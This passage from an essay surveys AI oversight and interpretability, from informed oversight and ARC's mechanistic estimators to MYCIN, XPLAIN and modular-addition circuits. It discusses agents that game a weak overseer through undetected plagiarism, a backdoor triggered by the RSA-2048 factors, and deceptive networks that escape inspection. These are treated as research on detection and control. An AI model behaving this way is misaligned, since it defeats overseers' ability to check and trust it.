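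The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proof, is a harder case. Suppose people come to trust his intuitions because those about provable theorems keep turning out right. He also has many intuitions that nobody can check. The record fits equally well with the hypothesis that his intuitions are true in general and the hypothesis that they are true only where people can check them. The first is arguably simpler, but if it starts out 99 times as likely as the second, it is still exactly 99 times as likely after a million successful checks.

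Dai pointed out that a scheme with many steps would have to rely on such odds repeatedly. If each of 100 independent components has a 99% chance of being reliable beyond its record, the chance that all of them are is only 37%. Christiano answered that a component that is right only where people check it is usually not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic if it pursues its own goals, for example by giving true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. We would expect such a component to have a good record, so the overseer has to know what is going on inside it.

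Under this rule, the overseer needs to know which facts a component has learned but can ignore the rest of how it works. However, the overseer may have to look inside the component to find out whether it has learned any facts. This is easy to determine for linear regression and much harder for a language model.

### The case of the copied essay

Informed oversight is the problem of training an agent when the overseer might miss something the agent knows. Plagiarism is the standard example. Suppose an agent has a library of a million books and the task of writing original essays. Its own essays are worth 6 points. A passage copied from an obscure book would be worth 8 if it were original, but because it is copied, it is really worth −10. The overseer has time to compare each essay with 1,000 books, so it finds the source of a copied essay once in a thousand times. The average reward for copying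 is

0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × (−10) = 7.98,

which is more than 6, and training teaches the agent to copy. This can happen even if the overseer is better than the agent at judging essays, because the agent knows which book it used and the overseer doesn't.

If the overseer dominates the agent, the problem disappears. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the reward be the overseer's estimate of U(a). Suppose the agent always picks the action with the higher reward. If it picks a<sub>1</sub> over a<sub>2</sub>, the overseer expects a<sub>1</sub> to be better. By dominance, an observer who knows all this expects a<sub>1</sub> to be better too. In the library example, the overseer would know about the copying and give a reward of −10, so the agent would write its own essays.

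In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tried to get the same result from a weaker overseer by making the penalty large enough to offset a small chance of detection. With the numbers above, a detected copy would have to score below −1,992 for copying to have a lower average score than honest work. If the overseer checked only a single random book per essay, the penalty would have to be about two million points. One difficulty is that the agent learns from the penalty only when it is caught, and even if it copied 1,000 essays in a row, there would be a 37% chance that the overseer caught none of them.

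An overseer who judges actions is worse off than one who chooses them because, Christiano argues, people who work out a good decision themselves usually know why it is good, unless they were lucky or ran a powerful search. Training is such a search. The overseer can study the same data as the agent, but it is far from obvious that its explicit methods would find everything that training found.

The argument also assumes that the agent keeps choosing whatever the overseer would reward, but there may be no overseer after training. An agent could have learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes, and to misbehave from then on. It would be a stretch to say that the agent "knows" during training that it will misbehave, so an overseer that knows everything the agent knows might not know this either.

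### When the thinking happened during training

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a related gap. Suppose a system reasons about how to deceive its programmers, and we replace it with a lookup table that lists the system's output for each input. An overseer who looks for hidden thoughts in the table will find none, because the table does no reasoning, but its outputs are just as deceptive as the original system's.

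Training can produce a network that resembles a giant lookup table, because the reasoning can happen in the optimisation process, with only its results stored in the network. Hubinger's example is distillation, in which one system trains another to reproduce its behaviour. If a powerful system with bad aims did the training, the new network might contain unsafe responses without any of the reasoning behind them. Even if the network were completely transparent, the overseer would also need to understand the training process.

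In the comments on Hubinger's post, Christiano agreed that the training process is what matters. The table itself is easy to dominate because it does no computation that the overseer has to match, but the process that wrote it can be very hard to dominate. An overseer therefore has a strong reason to examine the training as well as the trained network.

### How well the standard holds up

Dominance is defined from an observer's point of view, so whether an overseer meets the standard depends on who the observer is. The overseer must know every fact the observer knows. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* gave an extreme case in which the observer has just thought of a random number and the overseer fails because it doesn't know the number.

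Christiano hopes a better definition will remove this dependence, perhaps by defining justified belief directly, but sees no obvious way to do it. For now, a company's engineers might conclude that their system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Dominance also can't rule out bad luck, since a component may make an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that happens to be true. Christiano thinks this is acceptable because an observer would not have expected it, and the aim is to remove the reasons for expecting harm.

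The word "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. Christiano's guideline is that the program, not the person ascribing beliefs to it, must do the hard work of reaching them. A program that answers "yes" to everything will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the program has worked that out. A commenter argued that a program's outputs never determine its beliefs unless the observer assumes something about how rational it is. Christiano's approach partly avoids this objection because it doesn't look for a single correct set of beliefs. It still lacks a general way to tell which sets are reasonable, and so far Christiano has given only examples.

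Other commenters asked whether an adding machine has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes that JPEG is better. One participant suggested that the sorting algorithm quicksort could be said to believe that 5 is less than 6. Christiano was happy to allow all of these, and even to let an observer ascribe to an adding machine beliefs about which operations please God. Arbitrary beliefs don't make a program harder to dominate, because the difficulty comes only from work the program does that makes its beliefs accurate.

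This answer fits the distinction between mechanical and intelligent algorithms well. An overseer who knows why merge sort works can run it on the same list and get all the information the algorithm could reasonably be said to have. The table with the large determinant is also only a few lines of code, but it contains information about the stock market that the overseer does not get by reading those lines.

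### Explanations that people cannot read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for ways to explain networks in a form that a computer can use, whether or not a person can. *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows for explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, the hope is that a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters of its own.

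Such an explanation is an input to an algorithm that estimates how the network behaves on average, for example how often it causes a catastrophe. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the catastrophes, which is impractical when they are very rare. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

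ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, that lets a "mechanistic" estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator never assumes the inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator without any further explanation gives 100/2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in ten million, because it has no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

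*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for one class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The researchers estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input.

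For example, if a single unit replaces negative numbers with zero and its input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method starts from the known input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer in turn. It tracks means, variances and correlations, and for greater precision also higher-order terms that describe departures from a bell curve.

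For a network with n units in each layer, sampling reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough. At a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

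The results for rare events are the most relevant to an overseer. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling gives a worse probability estimate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than that to within 30%.

Random networks are a special case, however, because they have learned nothing. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that its estimators need no explanation because there is no structure to point out. In a trained network, particular higher-order terms may matter a great deal, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the estimator will need advice, updated at every training step, about which ones to track. No such method exists yet for trained networks in general. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains trained models with fewer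 than 1,500 parameters, including some that nobody has fully interpreted.

The plan to build the explanation during training leads to the same conclusion as Hubinger's lookup table. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by an ARC researcher, gives a cryptographic reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of them would show what the network contained, but someone who had watched it form during training could still know. ARC expects that building the explanation would take about as long as training.

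The overview suggests turning AlphaZero's short description (its training code and random seed) into a usable explanation by adding a longer program that produces the same network faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. It acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

An overseer who used such an explanation would have to trust the estimator and whatever produced the explanation, but would not have to understand the network. The estimator could be procedural code supported by a proof, as it is for random networks. The explanation is harder to guarantee, because ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check it. The guarantee would have to come from the process that produced the explanation during training.

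ARC does allow an overseer to rely on a track record for facts about the outside world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so an estimator has to learn this from samples. The overview defends this exception by arguing that training has optimised a network's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in that way. An overseer can therefore sample users' questions to learn what they usually ask, but can't conclude from a sample of harmless answers that the network is safe.

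## What hand-written code explains and what it leaves out

An overseer can read procedural code from start to finish, so it may seem that such code needs no explanation. A routine from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a medical program that researchers at MIT built in the 1970s, is a good test. The program recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous not far above the dose that helps. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, lists the steps by which it allowed for the calcium in a patient's blood. In modern notation they look like this:

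```
if serum_calcium > 10 or intravenous_calcium:
    calcium_factor = 0.75
    add "hypercalcemia" to reasons
else:
    calcium_factor = 1.00
    remove "hypercalcemia" from reasons
```

A reader can see from the code exactly what the program does. If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is getting calcium through a drip, it cuts the dose by a quarter and notes the reason. Otherwise it leaves the dose unchanged and deletes the note.

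The code doesn't show why calcium matters. High calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and together they can set off ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. The code also doesn't show why the limit is 10 or the factor 0.75. In a later version the limit was 11 and the factor 0.8, so a patient with a level of 10.5 would have got a reduced dose from the earlier version and a full dose from the later one. Both versions are equally easy to read, but neither contains evidence for its numbers.

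It is also hard to tell which lines matter. Setting the factor is a medical decision, while the lines about "reasons" only keep records. Swartout thought such bookkeeping was more likely to confuse a doctor than help.

This routine is therefore procedural code but, unlike merge sort, not a mechanical algorithm.

### MYCIN's rules and the reasons behind them

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers had worked out with physicians. When the program asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer, and type WHY again to see what that rule was for.

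In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the user to say whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). The first WHY showed that a "no" would rule out a suppressed immune system, and the second showed that this would rule out treatment with corticosteroids. The third led to a rule about meningitis: if the patient is taking steroids, and certain other conditions hold, the cause may be *E. coli* (with a certainty of 0.4) or one of two other bacteria.

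This trace is a faithful explanation, because MYCIN produced it from the same rules it used. But it didn't show users why steroids are relevant to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The traces also covered only part of the program. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) reports that the code that drew up the list of drugs was also written by people, but was opaque to users and played no part in the explanations.

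Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it. A doctor who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, for example if no other drug would save the child's life.

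Clancey found more unstated decisions in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule about alcoholic patients first checks that the patient is over 17, so the program doesn't ask whether a small child drinks. The same rule checks for meningitis, then for bacterial meningitis, before it considers particular bacteria, so MYCIN works from general diagnoses to specific ones. MYCIN tried different rules for the same goal in an arbitrary order, by rule number, but someone who reads only the rules can't tell which kind of order was chosen for a reason.

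Asking the experts about their rules has limited value. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason only slowly and tentatively.

Some of the reasons people give are also wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. This explanation still helps students remember a correct rule, though research has discredited it. A justification has to be true of the world, and an overseer can't check whether it is by comparing it with the code.

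A justification also has no natural stopping point. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to how the drug binds in bone, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey answers that an explanation is satisfying once it reaches something the reader already accepts, such as that a drug should not cause lasting harm to the body. How much explanation a rule needs therefore depends on the reader.

### A program that kept its reasons

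Programmers know why they write each step, but the finished program runs without that knowledge, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. With XPLAIN, Swartout tried to preserve those reasons by having a computer write the program and record how it arrived at each step.

People supplied XPLAIN with two collections of knowledge. The first contained facts, such as that high calcium and low potassium each make the heart's other pacemakers more active. The second contained general methods with blanks to fill in. One method was to lower a drug's dose if the patient has a finding that makes the drug's dangerous effect more likely. XPLAIN searched the facts for such findings and found high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. It then wrote a separate check for each.

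XPLAIN also had to handle patients with several of these problems. Before reducing the dose more than once, it checked that none of the problems caused another and that their effects were additive. It then looked for a way to make each reduction by multiplication, because subtracting 0.1 mg from a 0.25 mg dose three times, for example, would give a dose below zero.

When the new program asked for the calcium level, a doctor who typed "why?" got the medical reason. High calcium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, so the program lowers the digitalis dose if calcium is high.

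Having to supply reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. But the disease did not meet XPLAIN's requirement that the effects add up. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the program. The old code was clear about how it handled myxedema, but reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

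XPLAIN's justifications also had gaps. The developer supplied the numbers it needed, so it could explain why high calcium called for a lower dose but not why the factor was 0.8. It also could not explain its checks on combined effects, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects add up is a medical question. Finally, it had no way to show how much a recommendation mattered. If it recommended at 11 p.m. that a dose be given in three hours, a nurse who followed the advice exactly would wake the patient at 2 a.m., even though a few hours make little difference with digitalis.

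### Names for algorithms, and questions about them

Most programmers don't have a tool like XPLAIN and rely on comments. Comments are easy to add, but they can become wrong if a programmer changes the code and forgets to update them. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025) tested how much it helps to add a comment with just an algorithm's name and a link to its Wikipedia article.

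The 56 participants (25 students, 16 academics and 15 professional developers) worked on a Java program for a supermarket chain. Half saw the labels. In two exercises they answered questions about what the code did, and in the other two they had to find and fix a bug. One bug was in quicksort, which sorts a list by picking an element, the pivot, and moving smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other. The faulty version sometimes left the pivot in the wrong place, so it sorted some lists incorrectly.

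| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median score (out of 40.5) | 26.25 | 32.25 |
| Mean score | 25.77 | 30.12 |
| Mean time in minutes | 76.5 | 77.1 |

The median score was 6 points, or about 23%, higher with labels (p = 0.040). The labels accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in scores, while programming experience accounted for 56%. People with medium experience gained the most, 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.1 for the least experienced and 2.3 for the most experienced, although each of these subgroups had only about nine people per condition. The labels made no difference to how long people took, perhaps because many people used all the time they had.

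It makes sense that a name would help with the bugs, because the faulty quicksort is a definite procedure that only counts as faulty because it was supposed to sort. Some participants reported that, once they knew the algorithm, they could check the code against a mental list of what it should contain. The link also led to descriptions and reference implementations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the article.

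*XAlgo* (Rebanal, Combitsis and colleagues, 2021) looked at what beginners want to know about an algorithm. The researchers showed an animation of quicksort to 18 people with little or no programming experience. Nine of them could also ask questions of what they thought was a chatbot, but a researcher wrote the answers by following a fixed set of rules.

These nine people asked 88 questions about the algorithm. Of these questions, 42% were about concepts, such as what a pivot is, and 24% were about causes or purposes. In another 19%, the person wanted to confirm something they already suspected, and in 14% they wanted a description of what was happening. Only one question was about why the algorithm did one thing rather than another.

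One participant asked why the numbers 8 and 2 had moved. The answer was that 2 was smaller than the pivot, 3, that swapping the two numbers helped to separate the small ones from the large ones, and that this separation would let the program put the pivot in its correct place. Only the first reason comes straight from the code. For the other two, the researchers had to write by hand what each block of code was for. The concept questions needed a separate table of answers, also prepared by hand.

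Participants who could ask questions did no better on quizzes about the algorithm's next steps than those who saw only the animation. They rated their own understanding a point higher on a seven-point scale, but with nine people in each group, this difference could easily be chance. Some participants also found it hard to think of questions, which is a problem for any overseer who relies on asking the right ones.

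### Whether readable labels mean anything

Names can also make a system look clearer than it is. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to understand, but the calculations would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the diagram described how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

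Wentworth concludes that the labels account for most of a logic program's apparent interpretability. Interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, and writing "tree" on part of a diagram does not show that the part tracks trees. In this respect a logic program is no better than a neural network, and it may be worse, because its labels can make people think they understand parts that they don't.

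The 10 in the calcium routine is presumably in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit. Many countries measure calcium in millimoles per litre, where the same level is about 2.5. If a hospital fed such values into the program, the variable would still be named `serum_calcium`, but the first test would never detect a dangerous level. Labels can also be ambiguous to users. In trials of the Digitalis Advisor, the program asked whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", and one user wondered whether that included kidneys that were abnormal but not getting worse.

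One reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with the point but thought the title was too strong. If one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the first more interpretable. The reviewer suggested the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too", and expected this to happen if people scaled them up to billions of parts inferred from data. Another commenter doubted that such models would generally need fewer parameters than neural networks, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model.

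David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, made a different objection in the comments on *Cars and Elephants* (2022), a post about whether it might be better to build understandable systems than to reverse-engineer networks. He said Wentworth's argument concerns how symbols get their meaning, so it does not apply to the many interpretability projects that study how a system combines its concepts into a larger algorithm. Wentworth partly agreed, but replied that a tidy structure is of limited use if nobody knows what its parts pass to each other.

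Each is right about a different kind of code. Merge sort would be just as trustworthy with random variable names, because whether it works depends only on how the program compares and moves items. The calcium routine works only if its inputs are what their names suggest, and nothing inside the program can guarantee that. An overseer checking the second kind has to trace each input back to its source.

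### Why a formula does not explain a refusal

Courts have also had to decide what counts as an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. It applies whether or not the scoring software meets the EU's definition of an AI system.

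The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2025) ruled on 27 February 2025 that, to satisfy this right, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believes that some information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

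The Court's objection was that people can't follow a complex formula. But even a simple one leaves a lot out. Suppose an agency calculates

score = 500 + 3 × age − 40 × addresses in the past three years

and a company rejects anyone below 550. A 30-year-old with two recent addresses scores 510 and would have passed with one. This explains the calculation completely. But perhaps the applicant never moved, and the second address is a misspelling of the first. The applicant would have to see the data to discover this. And if the record is correct, the applicant may still ask why moving house should cost 40 points, which the formula can't answer.

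The ruling helps more with the first problem than with the second. A person who knows which data the agency used can correct errors in the data. But a description of the procedure may be accurate and clear even if nobody has a good reason for the 40.

### Justifying code and recovering a mechanism

To trust procedural code, an overseer needs to know what it is for and why its steps and numbers suit that purpose. Sometimes knowing the purpose is enough. Readers who know that a routine should sort a list can check whether it does. For the calcium routine, they also need facts about the heart, evidence for the limit and the factor, and some assurance about the inputs.

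Recording such reasons is much easier than reconstructing them. Swartout considered a program that would read existing code and infer the reasons behind it, but he expected it to need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN and to face ambiguity as well. For example, a factor of 0.67 for myxedema fits both the theory that the disease makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis and the theory that the drug stays in the body longer.

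A useful record would include the history of the code. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer regarded a justification as objective proof that a rule is correct, because people can find arguments for or against almost any rule as circumstances change. It is better to record what went wrong when people used the previous version. For the calcium routine, that would mean recording why the developers replaced 10 and 0.75 with 11 and 0.8.

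There are no such reasons to record for a trained network's parameters, so researchers have to propose a mechanism and test it, for example by changing part of the network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

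## Learned functions: readable training code, unreadable results

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all neural networks, takes only a few lines:

```
set every weight to a small random number
repeat many times:
    run the network on the training examples
    loss = how far its outputs are from the right answers
    for each weight:
        slope = how fast the loss rises as this weight rises
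    for each weight:
        weight = weight - learning_rate * slope
```

Each line of the training code has a reason that a reader can check. For example, if the loss rises as a weight increases, lowering the weight a little reduces the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w × x, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, and a reader can see that the trained network multiplies its input by about 3.

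With a few hundred thousand weights, the same code produces a list of numbers that nobody can read in this way. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, people understand exactly what arithmetic each neuron does (it adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function), but not why all this arithmetic results in the behaviour they see. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares the situation to early steam engines, which people knew how to use before they had thermodynamics to explain them.

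The training code doesn't determine which function training produces. Separate training runs of AlphaZero reach similar strength, but the resulting networks don't always judge positions alike. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained the system four times with different random seeds and examined the network's move probabilities for Black in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which many experts consider the two main replies equally good.

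| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one move, and the code is the same for all four. An overseer who wants to know what a particular network prefers, and why, has to examine that network.

### Pseudocode for a network

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed a demanding standard for examining a trained network, which he called mechanistic transparency. A tool would turn the network into something like pseudocode, a program written for human readers, which developers could understand without running the network. The pseudocode could use high-level operations such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each operation would have its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough for a person to work out their behaviour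 with pen and paper within an hour.

The pseudocode has to be faithful. If developers replaced every operation with its own pseudocode, and repeated this down to the most basic operations, they should get back the original network or one so similar that the differences don't matter. To be safe, Filan would deploy the reconstruction rather than the original. The operations also have to make sense to people. Dividing a 256-layer image classifier into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" is faithful but useless. A better description would show how edge detectors combine to find floppy ears, and how the network uses ears and textures to classify the whole picture.

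The result would be close to what Flint calls a comprehensible artifact, except that people would have to find the parts after training instead of choosing them beforehand. Filan wanted developers to be able to check a system for dangerous behaviour before it could do harm, including behaviour in situations they cannot simulate. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would pass every test, but complete pseudocode would contain that condition.

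Wei Dai doubted that anyone could read such pseudocode. Programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. Dai once rewrote a whole compression routine because he couldn't track down a bug in the original, and the clearer version ran significantly slower. Training that rewards only performance doesn't tend to produce clear code. Dai therefore expected the pseudocode of a human-level AI to have so many modules and interactions that no team could follow it. Training for both performance and clarity might be much harder, or even impossible.

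Filan proposed looking for a fairly simple quantity that could be added to the loss to make networks easier to understand, for example by making them more modular. Dai suggested the more modest plan of training modules separately and examining only the small ones that matter most for safety. Filan feared that developers would end up with either many small modules that they couldn't combine into a capable system or a few large ones that were still hard to read.

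Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected to the cost. In 2020, training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had by then spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah then raised the training cost by a factor of two for the time of the researchers who train the network, another two for trial runs, and perhaps ten for collecting data. After these corrections, understanding the network would still cost 1,250 times as much as training it.

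Filan replied that the first attempt had taught researchers what to look for, so later ones should be cheaper. Filan also estimated from published measurements that the cost of training rises with the number of parameters to the power of 1.6, so a network ten times as large costs about 40 times as much to train. If the work of understanding a network grew only in proportion to its size, Shah's ratio would fall by a factor of four with every tenfold increase in size, and understanding a network would cost the same as training it after a little more than five such increases. Shah found the estimate of training costs reasonable but doubted that the work of understanding would grow so slowly, because people may lack the concepts that stronger systems use.

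Shah also expected people's descriptions of the modules to be slightly wrong, just as programs have bugs even when programmers understand every line. Filan suggested training each module further until it matched its description. Shah suspected that the descriptions go wrong because no simple and exact one exists, in which case the extra training would not work well. Evan Hubinger thought that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished network is deceptive has already lost, and that developers should instead design training to avoid producing deceptive networks.

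### A network that adds by turning

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to meeting Filan's standard for one small network. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It was a one-layer transformer (the design behind language models) with 512 neurons in its main processing layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

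A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead represents the numbers as points spaced around a circle and adds them by rotation. A full turn leads back to the start, which has the same effect as subtracting 113.

It uses five circles, each with its own frequency k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, the number n lies at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The network's first step turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

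cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The network adds up the cosines from the five circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

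Take 100 + 50 on the circle with frequency 14. After dropping whole turns, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 50 at 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is exactly where 37 lies. But 45 lies at 65/113, almost the same place, so this circle alone barely distinguishes the right answer from a wrong one. The other circles settle the matter. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 | Total from all five |
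|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

The training code contains no trigonometry, so the researchers had to confirm that the network works this way, first by looking for the predicted quantities inside it. The embedding, the table of weights that represents the input numbers, had significant components at only six frequencies, including the five that the later layers use. Ten directions in the neurons' activity, two for each of these five frequencies, should carry the sines and cosines of a + b, and the predicted function accounted for more than 93% of the variation along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

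A description could fit this well and still miss what matters for the output, so Nanda and colleagues also changed parts of the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
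| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

The last change made the network worse than random guessing, while replacing the scores with the researchers' own formula improved it. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a match between outputs because they test the intermediate steps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of a faithful explanation.

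Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues see when training produced it. The network answered its training examples perfectly early on but did badly on new pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. By measuring how well the five frequencies worked on their own, Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the circles while still relying on memorised answers for much of its output, and the test results gave no sign that the algorithm was forming. It then shed the memorised answers, because training penalised large weights and the circles needed less weight.

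The explanation falls short of Filan's standard in some respects. The other 79 neurons don't fit the formulas as well, and the five cosines account for only 95% of the variation in the final scores. An overseer doesn't need an explanation of this network anyway, since a computer can check all 12,769 inputs in a moment. The study took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits on much harder tasks.

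Assuming that another network uses the same method is also risky. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. A theory of training can predict some of the details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studied a simpler two-layer network, reports that the random starting weights determine which frequencies the neurons end up with. But researchers developed this theory after others had found the frequencies by examining trained networks.

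Networks learned multiplication modulo a prime just as well, but their weights seemed to use all frequencies at once, so researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since 3<sup>1</sup> to 3<sup>6</sup> leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, the weights turn out to use a few frequencies, and the network is again adding on a circle.

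A network that resists analysis may therefore still have a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, so studying the networks' mechanisms is a sound approach. They acknowledge that this approach depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the explanations they extract. The arithmetic networks support the conjecture, but mathematicians already knew everything these networks had learned, so chess is a harder test.

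### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

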